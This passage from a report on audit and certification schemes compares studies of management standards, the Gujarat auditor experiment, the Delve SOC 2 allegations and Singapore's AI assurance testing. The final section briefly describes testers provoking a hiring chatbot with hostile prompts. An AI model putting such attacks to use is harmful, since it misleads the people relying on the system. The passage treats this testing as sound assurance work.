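| | Dutch audit, 2022 | Dutch survey, 2024 | Comptroller's reviews of New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Documents on each algorithm | Questionnaire answers | Agencies' policies and records of their tools |
| Controls | Graded for effectiveness | Asked whether a risk assessment existed | Examined whether the city had rules and procedures |
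| Code or model | Viewed the models and got a general explanation, with gaps for the photo checker | Not examined | Not the subject of the reviews |
| Outputs | Asked whether agencies had checked them | Asked whether systems met expectations | Asked whether agencies tracked them |

Even in 2022, the Court relied on documents, interviews and what its auditors observed during those interviews. This evidence was enough to expose missing safeguards, but not to establish whether the algorithms made fair or correct decisions. The Court says it cannot rule out bias because most agencies had not looked for it. Similarly, in the COVID-19 support scheme, the agency used past experience to improve its algorithm but had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so nobody knew whether the algorithm approved and rejected the right applications.

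The Court also examines only three algorithms in each annual audit of the government, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the interior ministry to parliament. At that rate, it would need 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems in use in 2024, even if agencies never added or changed one.

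For this kind of audit, auditors have to answer dozens of questions about each algorithm, read the evidence, interview staff and consider the agency's objections. They also have to audit the rest of the government's spending and performance, so choosing the riskiest algorithms makes good use of their time. One audit can cover a lot of people. The system that calculates housing benefit and other allowances pays out €15.8 billion a year to 5.7 million households, according to government answers published by the Tweede Kamer, although the Court audited only its housing benefit rules.

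If a Dutch ministry recruited staff with the CV-screening tool, and the Court chose the tool as one of its three for the year, the auditors would ask how the ministry checks it for bias. If the ministry could produce only the vendor's old figure of 0.90, it would probably fail on that point and would have good reason to test the updated version. The auditors would not normally count the interviews themselves, so the 0.70 would be found only if the ministry then counted them.

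## Earlier management standards: what certification did to safety, pollution and security

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know much about how certification affects AI systems. But older standards for workplace safety, the environment, quality and information security share its structure and audit method, and researchers have had more than twenty years to compare certified organisations with uncertified ones. In several of these fields, certification seems to have improved results, though by less than a simple comparison suggests and not at every certified site.

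### Workplace injuries: the selection effect and the 20% reduction

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace health and safety, and the basis for today's ISO 45001. It required certain processes and procedures but set no limit on injuries. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tested whether certified workplaces were nonetheless safer. They combined 1995 to 2016 certification records from some of the world's largest certifiers with US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual workplaces.

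The study found a selection effect, with workplaces that sought the certificate already having fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Bureau Veritas, a certifier that summarised a 2021 version of the study, reports that each additional case was associated with a 21% lower chance of adopting the standard.

To estimate the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to seek a certificate, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. Certification reduced total injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%.

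The two effects add up, as an example with invented starting figures shows:

| Cases per year | Before certification | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertified workplace | 10 | 10 |
| Certified workplace | 8 | 6.4 |

The last column shows 36% fewer cases at the certified workplace, but the certificate can't be credited with all of that difference, because 2 of the 3.6 missing cases were missing from the start. For a customer who just wants a safe supplier, the certificate is a good sign whatever the cause. The cause matters a lot to a government thinking of making certification compulsory, since the selection effect disappears once every workplace has to have a certificate. The government could hope for a 20% reduction at most, and perhaps less if reluctant employers put in less effort.

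Employers supply the injury figures themselves, but to a statistical agency rather than to customers, so they have little reason to understate injuries. A manager who is proud of a certificate might still discourage staff from reporting minor ones.

Other comparisons have been less favourable. In one, certified workplaces had 14% fewer severe accidents than a control group of 12,297 uncertified workplaces two years before certification, and 15% fewer three years after. This difference looks almost entirely like a selection effect, with safer workplaces more likely to seek certification, unless the workplaces improved while preparing for the audit. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, certification was only loosely related to accident rates and was more common in more dangerous industries, so the selection effect there was in the opposite direction.

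The type of workplace may explain some of the variation. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 listed US manufacturers and found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability were all better after certification than would have been expected without it. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects the others. This makes sense, since a small workshop can probably manage its hazards without much of a system.

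### ISO 14001 and compliance with clean air rules

ISO 14001 is the equivalent standard for environmental management. A certified facility must have a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems, but it can keep its certificate without showing that it breaks fewer environmental laws. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined whether certified facilities broke fewer environmental laws anyway.

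The sample was 3,709 US facilities classed as major sources of air pollution, 151 of which had a certificate by December 2001. The outcome was the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that a facility was out of compliance with clean air rules. This is a good measure because regulators decide whether a facility is out of compliance, usually after a formal warning and several further steps, and the facility can't improve its result by writing a better report.

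On average, certified facilities spent 11.4% of the time out of compliance and uncertified ones 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. This gap is uncertain, because Potoski and Prakash also give 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which is impossible if the uncertified 96% of facilities averaged 12.5%. Using a statistical model, however, they estimate the effect of certification at 7.7 percentage points, which they describe as about 25 days a year.

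The model's estimate is so much larger because of which facilities joined. Facilities with perfect records and those always in violation seldom sought a certificate. Facilities that had been out of compliance about half the time were nearly twice as likely to seek one, and frequent inspections also made joining more likely. If facilities with middling records joined and then did slightly better than average, they must have improved. By the model's estimate, they would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without certification.

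The 19% is a model estimate, so its accuracy depends on the model's assumptions. Potoski and Prakash assume that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. They argue that US clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting procedures, not amounts of pollution. But a heavy polluter might also comply less often because it has more equipment that can go wrong. Potoski and Prakash report that their result doesn't depend on this assumption and that certified facilities also do better in simpler models. The margin of error is wide, however. The standard error is 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% range for the effect of about 1 to 14 points, or 4 to 52 days a year. The study is therefore stronger evidence that certification helped than of how much it helped.

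Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits make ISO 14001 work, because they make it harder to join the standard and then ignore it, but they had no direct evidence of this. They contrast it with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that also asks members to adopt an environmental management system. In a 2000 study, King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care reduced members' emissions. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because King and Lenox measured pollution while Potoski and Prakash measured legal compliance. In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski conclude that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average.

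### ISO 9001: a quality standard's effect on workers

ISO 9001 mainly concerns quality management, not safety, but its procedures could plausibly make work safer or more monotonous. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted the standard with a matched control group, nearly 1,000 companies in all. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

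The survival result is the largest and the easiest to doubt, because a company that expects to close next year is unlikely to pay for a certificate this year. Matching companies on size and industry can't fully correct for this, since managers know things about their prospects that aren't in the data. The injury result is more relevant to AI governance, because a certificate for quality management turned out to be weak evidence about safety. Similarly, a well-run process for developing AI may be weak evidence about bias if nobody set out to reduce bias.

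### Decoupling: holding the certificate without doing the work

An average effect can hide large differences between certificate holders. Researchers call it "decoupling" when an organisation formally adopts a standard but keeps its daily practice separate from it. For example, a plant's procedure might require a weekly valve inspection that nobody carries out, and a supervisor might fill in the missing forms the day before the audit. The management scholar Olivier Boiral, who interviewed people at certified organisations, described such adoption as ceremonial, performed for auditors and customers.

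In *Why do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, Yin and Schmeidler surveyed ISO 14001 certificate holders in the United States. They found that facilities varied greatly in how they had implemented the standard, and that this variation affected its environmental results. Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared certified facilities with uncertified ones and found no significant overall difference in environmental performance. Only the certified facilities that implemented the standard well did better than the uncertified ones.

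Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that poor implementers in that study were firms that had not put much time or money into maintaining and updating their management systems. The distinction therefore depends partly on what firms do after the audit. It doesn't settle what caused the better results, because a firm that keeps its management system up to date is probably also more likely to fix leaks. Selection can bias comparisons among certified firms, as it does comparisons between certified and uncertified firms.

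Decoupling also means that the 20% reduction in injuries may not be spread evenly across certified workplaces. The average would be 20% if every workplace had 20% fewer cases, but also if half of them cut cases by 40% and the other half, starting from the same number of cases, changed only their paperwork. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell which half a supplier belongs to.

Researchers disagree about when decoupling is most likely. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms during the economic crisis, argues that the effect of outside pressure depends on its intensity and may not be linear. A supplier that wants a certificate mainly to satisfy a customer has an obvious reason to do the minimum, and may provide nothing more if the customer asks only for a copy of the certificate. A customer who visits the plant and asks to see last month's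 inspections gives the supplier a reason to carry them out. An employer buying AI software could apply similar pressure by asking for the latest bias test.

### Information security and the Cyber Essentials claims figures

ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is the earlier standard most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. Under both, organisations choose and justify their own controls, so a certificate doesn't guarantee any particular safeguard. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which consultants carried out for Britain's technology ministry, included 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certification but had not joined the government's own scheme, Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of that scheme's basic technical controls. The sample is small, and some of the organisations may have had good reasons to omit a control. Still, a buyer may not expect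 a supplier with an international security certificate to lack basic protections.

Cyber Essentials, by contrast, requires every member to have controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malware and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes an online assessment, has someone at board level sign it off, and supplies documents for a certification body to review. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Certificates last one year. In the 12 months to February 2024, 31,294 organisations had the basic certificate, and about a third of them also had Plus.

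The British government's favourite evidence for the scheme is that its members make fewer insurance claims. The reported difference has grown. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Annual Review 2022* reported that small and medium-sized members were 60% less likely to claim. The following year's review reported that members made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. In October 2024 the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said members were 92% less likely to claim, as The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports. In February 2026 the UK government's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* repeated the 92% figure, dated it to "last year" and added that it was "proving it works". Anne W, the centre's head of industry assurance, attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification.

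The comparison is better than one between all members and all other businesses, because every business in it has the same policy. But it doesn't include claims from before certification, so nobody can subtract the difference that was already there. To see how large that difference could be, suppose certification does nothing, careful firms make 1 claim per 100 firms each year, and careless firms make 10.

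| | Careful | Careless | Claims per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 95% | 5% | 1.45 |
| Uncertified | 20% | 80% | 8.2 |

The certified firms make 82% fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect. The proportions are invented and rather extreme, but they show that a figure like 80% can't prove by itself that certification works.

Selection may explain some of the gap. Fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate in early 2024, so members are an unusual group. Members told DSIT it was highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the scheme, and DSIT suggests that they may be more inclined towards security to begin with. How firms get the insurance may also add to the gap. Certified firms can get cover free, whereas a firm that paid for the same policy may have expected trouble and may be more likely to remember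 that it can claim.

Selection could also make the scheme look worse than it is. Large businesses are far more likely to be certified than tiny ones, and they have more computers and staff for criminals to target. Government contracts were the main reason 35% of members gave for first getting certified, so being unusually careful was not why many of them joined. Researchers could test the scheme better by tracking claims before and after certification at firms that needed it to win a government contract, and over the same period at similar firms whose contracts didn't require it.

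More direct evidence that the controls work comes from a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, which DSIT cites. The controls mitigated 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities, and none were mitigated without them. The study tested the controls, not what certified firms do every day, but it makes a real reduction in claims quite believable. Firms' own opinions are much less helpful. DSIT surveyed 606 current or former members and 516 organisations that had never joined. Both groups were similarly confident about their understanding of security, and the evaluators suspected overconfidence.

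### Why the results might carry over to AI

The case for optimism about ISO/IEC 42001 is that its method has worked before. The older management standards don't require specific results either, and certifiers such as BSI and DNV audit them under the same general rules. If auditing a factory's procedures can reduce injuries by 20%, it is wrong to dismiss an AI management certificate just because the auditor never tests a model.

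Procedures may also help AI developers in the same way. Potoski and Prakash distinguish companies that break rules deliberately from those that don't know the rules or don't notice they are breaking them. A management system can help the second group. The developers who released a hiring tool without repeating its bias test may have forgotten to do so. If so, a release checklist would have reminded them. Lo and colleagues' results are also mildly encouraging, because AI systems are often complex, and a change in one part can have unexpected effects elsewhere.

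Decoupling would presumably carry over to AI standards just as easily. An AI company can write an impact assessment that no developer reads, and an auditor with a few days on site may have trouble distinguishing it from one that changed a product.

### Counting harms and keeping up with updates

Researchers could evaluate OHSAS 18001 because injuries are visible and American employers have to record them. Air pollution is harder to see, but inspectors check for violations and large plants report their emissions. There is no similar record of the women a hiring tool wrongly rejects unless someone compares selection rates.

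This matters for managers as well as researchers. A safety manager can use an accident log to decide which machine to fix first and to check whether the fix worked. Without a similar record, the managers of an AI system can follow every procedure and not notice that the procedures are failing. Some AI harms can be counted, as New York's bias audits show. It is much harder to count the cases in which a chatbot gave somebody bad advice that they followed, or to agree on what qualifies as such a case.

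Employers also bear some of the harm when their own workers get hurt, through lost time and compensation, so a safety management system helps them do something they already have reason to do. A biased hiring tool mostly harms rejected applicants. Pollution is the closer comparison, because there too the company benefits and outsiders suffer. ISO 14001 still seems to have helped with pollution, but among facilities that already faced binding rules and government inspectors. Potoski and Prakash explicitly decline to claim that it would work if those rules were weaker. Binding rules are weaker for most AI systems, at least until the EU's high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

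Finally, AI models can change between audits much faster than most factories do. A good management system has a procedure for factory changes such as a new machine or temporary staff. But installing a machine takes weeks and is easy to see, while a developer can replace a model in an afternoon without visibly changing the product. Aravind and Christmann's distinction between firms that keep their management systems up to date and firms that don't is therefore likely to matter even more for AI.

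Fast updates also cause problems for researchers. Viswanathan and colleagues used certification data covering more than two decades, and by the time they published, ISO 45001 had replaced the standard they studied. That did little harm, because the new standard builds on the old one and workplace hazards, such as falls from ladders, are still the same. A study of ISO/IEC 42001 that took as long would describe AI systems that nobody uses any more. To get an answer sooner, researchers would need to start collecting comparable measurements, such as monthly impact ratios, from companies that have not yet applied for a certificate.

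## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: an Indian experiment and the Delve allegations

Certifiers of AI management systems and New York's bias auditors are usually chosen and paid by the companies they check. If an auditor writes an unfavourable report, the company can hire someone else next year. A lenient auditor may also attract clients that a strict one would lose. But an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence, and customers might stop trusting its certificates. It is hard to know which pressure is stronger, because outsiders seldom have a second measurement to compare with the auditor's.

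Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They changed how some auditors were assigned and paid, then measured the auditors' honesty and the factories' pollution.

### The old audit system in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to undergo an annual audit. The plants in the experiment hired private firms to do the audits. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the results to the state's pollution regulator.

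The rules looked strict. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. It could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certification for filing a false report, and a plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

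Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements and making up the results.

### Random assignment, flat pay and repeat measurements

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to have this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

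| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements. They tested for the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Their colleges audited a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors for clients.

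Checking one reading in five may sound lax, but each auditor had several plants. If an auditor invented its readings at ten plants, and the checkers picked each plant independently, the chance that they would visit at least one was

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

In the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccurate readings, though auditors may have feared losing future work. In the second year they ranked the auditors by how far their readings differed from the repeat measurements. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

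Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. The regulator never saw these, and they did not affect anyone's pay. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each set of rules with what the plants actually emitted.

### False reports and actual pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. A reading slightly under the limit makes a plant look compliant without being low enough to raise suspicion.

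The results for all the air and water pollutants together were similar:

| Readings within the legal limit | According to auditors | According to repeat measurements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they too reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the rules changed auditors' behaviour rather than simply attracting more honest auditors.

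The researchers arranged another round of measurements about six months after the last audits to find out whether the plants themselves had changed. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, was 203 milligrams per litre for one common measure of organic pollution in water at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30.

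The size of this effect is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue that these readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

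The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from 57% to 60%, a change that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made the large cuts in pollution, and many of them probably stayed above the limit. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%. Accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them.

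The Gujarat experiment is rare causal evidence that auditing rules can change what a company does as well as what its auditor writes, because plants were randomly assigned to the new rules. Researchers studying OHSAS 18001 and ISO 14001 had to adjust for differences between workplaces that sought a certificate and those that did not.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which change mattered most. The new rules combined randomly assigned auditors, a flat fee from a central fund, higher pay for auditors and repeat measurements, and the sample was too small to test each change separately.

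The parts probably need each other. Auditors who were paid more but never checked could have kept the money and still invented the readings. Random assignment without adequate pay would have left them unable to afford the work. Repeat measurements alone would have discouraged false reports, but plants could still have looked for the most lenient auditor.

The bonuses are a partial exception because they started a year later. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump elsewhere. This suggests that auditors became more honest once accuracy affected their pay. But the researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random, so another change between the two years could explain part of the jump.

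Other features of the experiment limit what a government could conclude from it. The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so the plants didn't pay for their audits, whereas a government would probably have to charge them. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period plants or auditors might learn to bribe the people who make the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but the cost leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

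### What DeepDelver alleged about Delve

A dispute over Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, has raised similar questions about software companies. Delve sells a platform that helps companies prepare for security and privacy audits. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous article published in March, alleged that the company supplied invented evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed a client. The author claims to work for a former Delve customer and to have compared notes with other customers.

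Most of the allegations concern SOC 2, a widely used American form of security audit. The client describes its systems and security measures, and an independent accounting firm tests those measures and writes an opinion. Customers often ask software suppliers for the resulting report before signing a contract.

In December 2025 an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's clients that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been publicly accessible. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed the leak but assured clients that their reports remained valid, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. DeepDelver later published an analysis of 575 leaked files, 494 of them draft SOC 2 reports and the rest forms for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001.

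| What DeepDelver counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Draft reports with the same sentence about scanning devices for threats | 493 of 494 |
| Draft reports with the same grammatical mistake about security policies | 492 of 494 |
| Reports on how controls worked over a period, called Type II | 259 |
| Type II reports stating that no security incidents occurred | 259 of 259 |
| Type II reports stating that no significant staff changes occurred | 259 of 259 |

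Many small companies may well have had no security incident in three months, but it is much less believable that none of 259 had a significant change in key staff. DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion, even though the client hadn't yet described its company or signed anything.

The allegations about invented evidence rest more on the author's own experience. According to the article, the platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, three standard "security incidents" for a simulation exercise, and a list of ten default risks. Delve also allegedly marked training and background checks as complete for employees who had undergone neither.

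DeepDelver admits that their employer adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long, and kept quiet when the platform gave customers false answers about its security. A client that mainly wants a report to show to customers has little reason to complain about an easy audit, at least until a customer asks to see the evidence.

The low price is another similarity to Gujarat. DeepDelver says Delve first asked for $15,000, then accepted $6,000 and added ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which security experts try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the test never happened and that Delve told the client an automated scan was enough. A low price doesn't prove fraud, since a start-up may sell at a loss to win customers, but a buyer should ask how anyone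 could do the work for that money.

The article also alleges that two audit firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months. If so, the conflict of interest would be worse than with an ordinary client, because an auditor who displeased the platform could lose hundreds of clients' fees instead of one.

### Delve's denial and its account of templates

Delve denied in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it issues reports or produces fake evidence. It said that clients could choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent firms, and that these auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It described the board minutes and policies as templates that clients were responsible for changing. It also said that similar wording was to be expected because clients follow the same standards, and that auditors had supplied the report templates.

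This account could explain much of the repeated text. Two companies with the same security measure may well describe it in the same words, and an auditor may test it in the same way. The account less easily explains why a template would include test results, particularly results about events at a specific company, such as staff changes.

Delve says it provides a draft report before the auditors test anything. Delve and its accusers therefore agree that a draft comes first, but they dispute whether the auditors then did real work. The leaked drafts can't settle this, because an auditor could have run the tests later and corrected the text. Settling it would require comparing the final reports with the auditors' records of what they tested and when.

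Two weeks later, Kaushik apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company offered free repeat audits and penetration tests, and stopped any automation that interacted with audits. It also began removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, though its first response had called the firms in its network "established". Kaushik still denied the allegations, writing that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen data for a smear campaign. In a video reported by The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, he said the posts took data "out of context". Whether the data was stolen has no bearing on whether the reports were sound.

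### How investors, customers and accountants responded

Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises start-ups, cut ties with Delve. Selin Kocalar, Delve's other founder, described this as "parting ways". Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in the company, deleted posts about it but later restored the main one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

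TechInformed reports that LiteLLM, an AI software company whose earlier certification Delve had reportedly handled, announced on 30 March that it would seek new SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certification through Vanta, a rival platform. It was also looking for independent auditors to check its compliance.

These were business decisions, and they don't establish that any report was false. Analytics Drift reported no formal regulatory action as of 4 April. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real security.

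The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body behind SOC 2, has tightened its oversight of SOC 2 auditors in general, which is not a finding against Delve or its auditors. Accounting firms in the AICPA's programme review one another's work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA staff planned from 1 June to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, contact the lead reviewers early and help them choose which audits to examine. The AICPA's concern predated DeepDelver's article, as the magazine had warned in February that promises of "fast and easy" audits threatened SOC reports' credibility.

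The dispute has mainly concerned security and privacy standards. YesPress lists ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act among the frameworks Delve covered, but DeepDelver's analysis of the leaked reports does not show that anyone issued a false AI certificate. The case still matters to AI companies because they can use the same kind of platform to prepare for an AI management audit.

### Could AI schemes borrow from Gujarat?

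AI certification already has some safeguards against the conduct DeepDelver alleged. Certifiers under ISO/IEC 42006 may not advise their clients on AI management, someone outside the audit team makes the final certification decision, and accreditation bodies observe some audits. A certifier that signed conclusions written by its client's software supplier would struggle to defend that under these rules.

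However, Gujarat's old system also had certified auditors, limits on their workload and the threat of losing certification, and it still produced false reports on a large scale. Watching real audits is a useful addition, but an auditor is likely to be more careful when observed, whereas auditors in the experiment didn't know which readings someone would check.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the EU AI Act's procedure for notified bodies and New York City's hiring law do not require random assignment of assessors, flat pay from a common fund, bonuses for accuracy or routine surprise tests by a second assessor. The closest equivalent in New York was the State Comptroller's second review of 32 companies, but his staff checked the city's enforcement and did not rerun the hiring tools.

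Random assignment of auditors would be easiest to introduce where audits are compulsory. New York City, for example, could charge employers a standard fee and assign each one a bias auditor at random. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, so if one certifier assigned auditors this way, a company that feared a strict auditor could go to another certifier or do without a certificate. Even in Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in the study filed no audit report in a given year, despite the legal penalties.

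Giving auditors a new client every year would also waste expertise, because an auditor may need weeks to understand how a complicated AI system works. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. The company still couldn't dismiss the auditor over a bad report, but the two would have more time to become friendly.

More honest audits might also achieve less in New York than in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant. Since the city's hiring law has no pass mark, the threat of a discrimination lawsuit would have to pressure employers to act on bad results, as the threat of disconnection pressured plants in Gujarat.

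The AICPA may be able to try some of these ideas in a certification for AI systems and agents that it is piloting with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The full launch is expected in early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy. A new scheme could set aside part of each fee for surprise checks from the start, before assessors and clients get used to working without them.

A checker of the hiring tool would need to put CVs through the version that employers are using, just as the colleges in Gujarat took their own samples from the chimney and the wastewater outlet. Recalculating the auditor's figures from the same records would only give 0.90 again. The checker would also need to record which version was tested, so that an update between the two tests doesn't make an honest auditor look dishonest.

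## Testing the deployed system instead of its paperwork

In Singapore, a government-backed foundation has arranged for outside specialists to test AI products that companies were already using. Singapore also has a voluntary testing framework, AI Verify, which combines technical tests with checks on a company's processes. Seth and Sankarapu describe its structure as "principle-to-test-to-questionnaire". For the hiring tool, the principle would be fairness and the test would produce an impact ratio. The questionnaire could cover what the test can't measure, such as who chose the limit and who reads the results.

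The two parts complement each other, since test results go out of date unless someone has to repeat the tests, and a company can follow a procedure for years without measuring a selection rate. But a company can complete both parts itself, and the result is then a self-declaration that includes test results.

### Seventeen applications and sixteen testers

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, described in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), left out the process checks and used outside testers. The foundation and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the pilot in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations that deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Sixteen of the applications were already live, though seven of these were in beta or open only to some users. Testers had to examine the whole application, not just the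 language model inside it.

Each deployer decided which risks mattered most, and the testers examined some of them. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total. Finding suitable test data was a challenge in 13 of the 17 projects. A public benchmark can show whether a chatbot produces offensive text, but not whether it answers correctly from a bank's internal documents.

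IMDA and the foundation did not seek access to the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it also meant that the pilot did not count how many applications failed or how many companies fixed something afterwards. The pilot is good evidence that outside testing is practical and fairly cheap, but not that it made the applications better.

### A hospital application, tested step by step

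Changi General Hospital in Singapore built an application that summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up under US medical guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) explains how the consultancy SoftServe tested it on about 100 anonymised past reports, for which the hospital and its medical experts had supplied the correct answers. SoftServe ran four checks:

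1. It compared the extracted facts with the correct ones.
2. It compared the recommendation with the correct one.
3. It checked that the extracted facts were consistent with one another. For example, if a report mentions no adenomas (a type of polyp), the summary shouldn't give a size for the largest one.
4. It used a program containing the guidelines to check whether the recommendation followed from the extracted facts.

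The work took about 30 hours. The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe shared some of what they learned. Sometimes the application got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation, because more than one fact could lead to the same advice. A tester who looked only at the final recommendation would have missed these errors. Suppose either a large polyp or a high number of polyps calls for an early follow-up. The application could misread the size and still be right because of the number, but the same mistake could harm a patient with only one large polyp.

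SoftServe's own program didn't cover some unusual cases, so a mismatch between the program and the application did not always mean there was an error in the application.

The hospital changed its prompt so that the application would list the facts in a format the test program could read. The case study suggests that the application could also quote the passage behind each fact, which would let a doctor check it quickly. The case study reports no change to the application in response to the errors.

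### The 2026 follow-up and a hiring product

The pilot's successor began in July 2025 and is still running, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). IMDA also used lessons from the pilot to write voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

One sandbox project closely resembles the CV-screening example. impress.ai sells Savos, a hiring product that scores CVs against a job description and interviews candidates by chat with no human involved. The testing firm Asenion sampled its library of 50,000 synthetic CVs and calculated impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, as New York City's law requires. Asenion then created a second set of CVs to match the make-up of Singapore's population.

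For the chat interviews, Asenion tried to provoke bad behaviour with hostile prompts. It stopped testing each kind of risk as soon as one attack succeeded. If none did, it continued until it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was no higher than 1%. This rule is strict and limits the amount of testing, but a tester who stops at the first success can't tell the developer whether the attack works one time in three or one time in 300.

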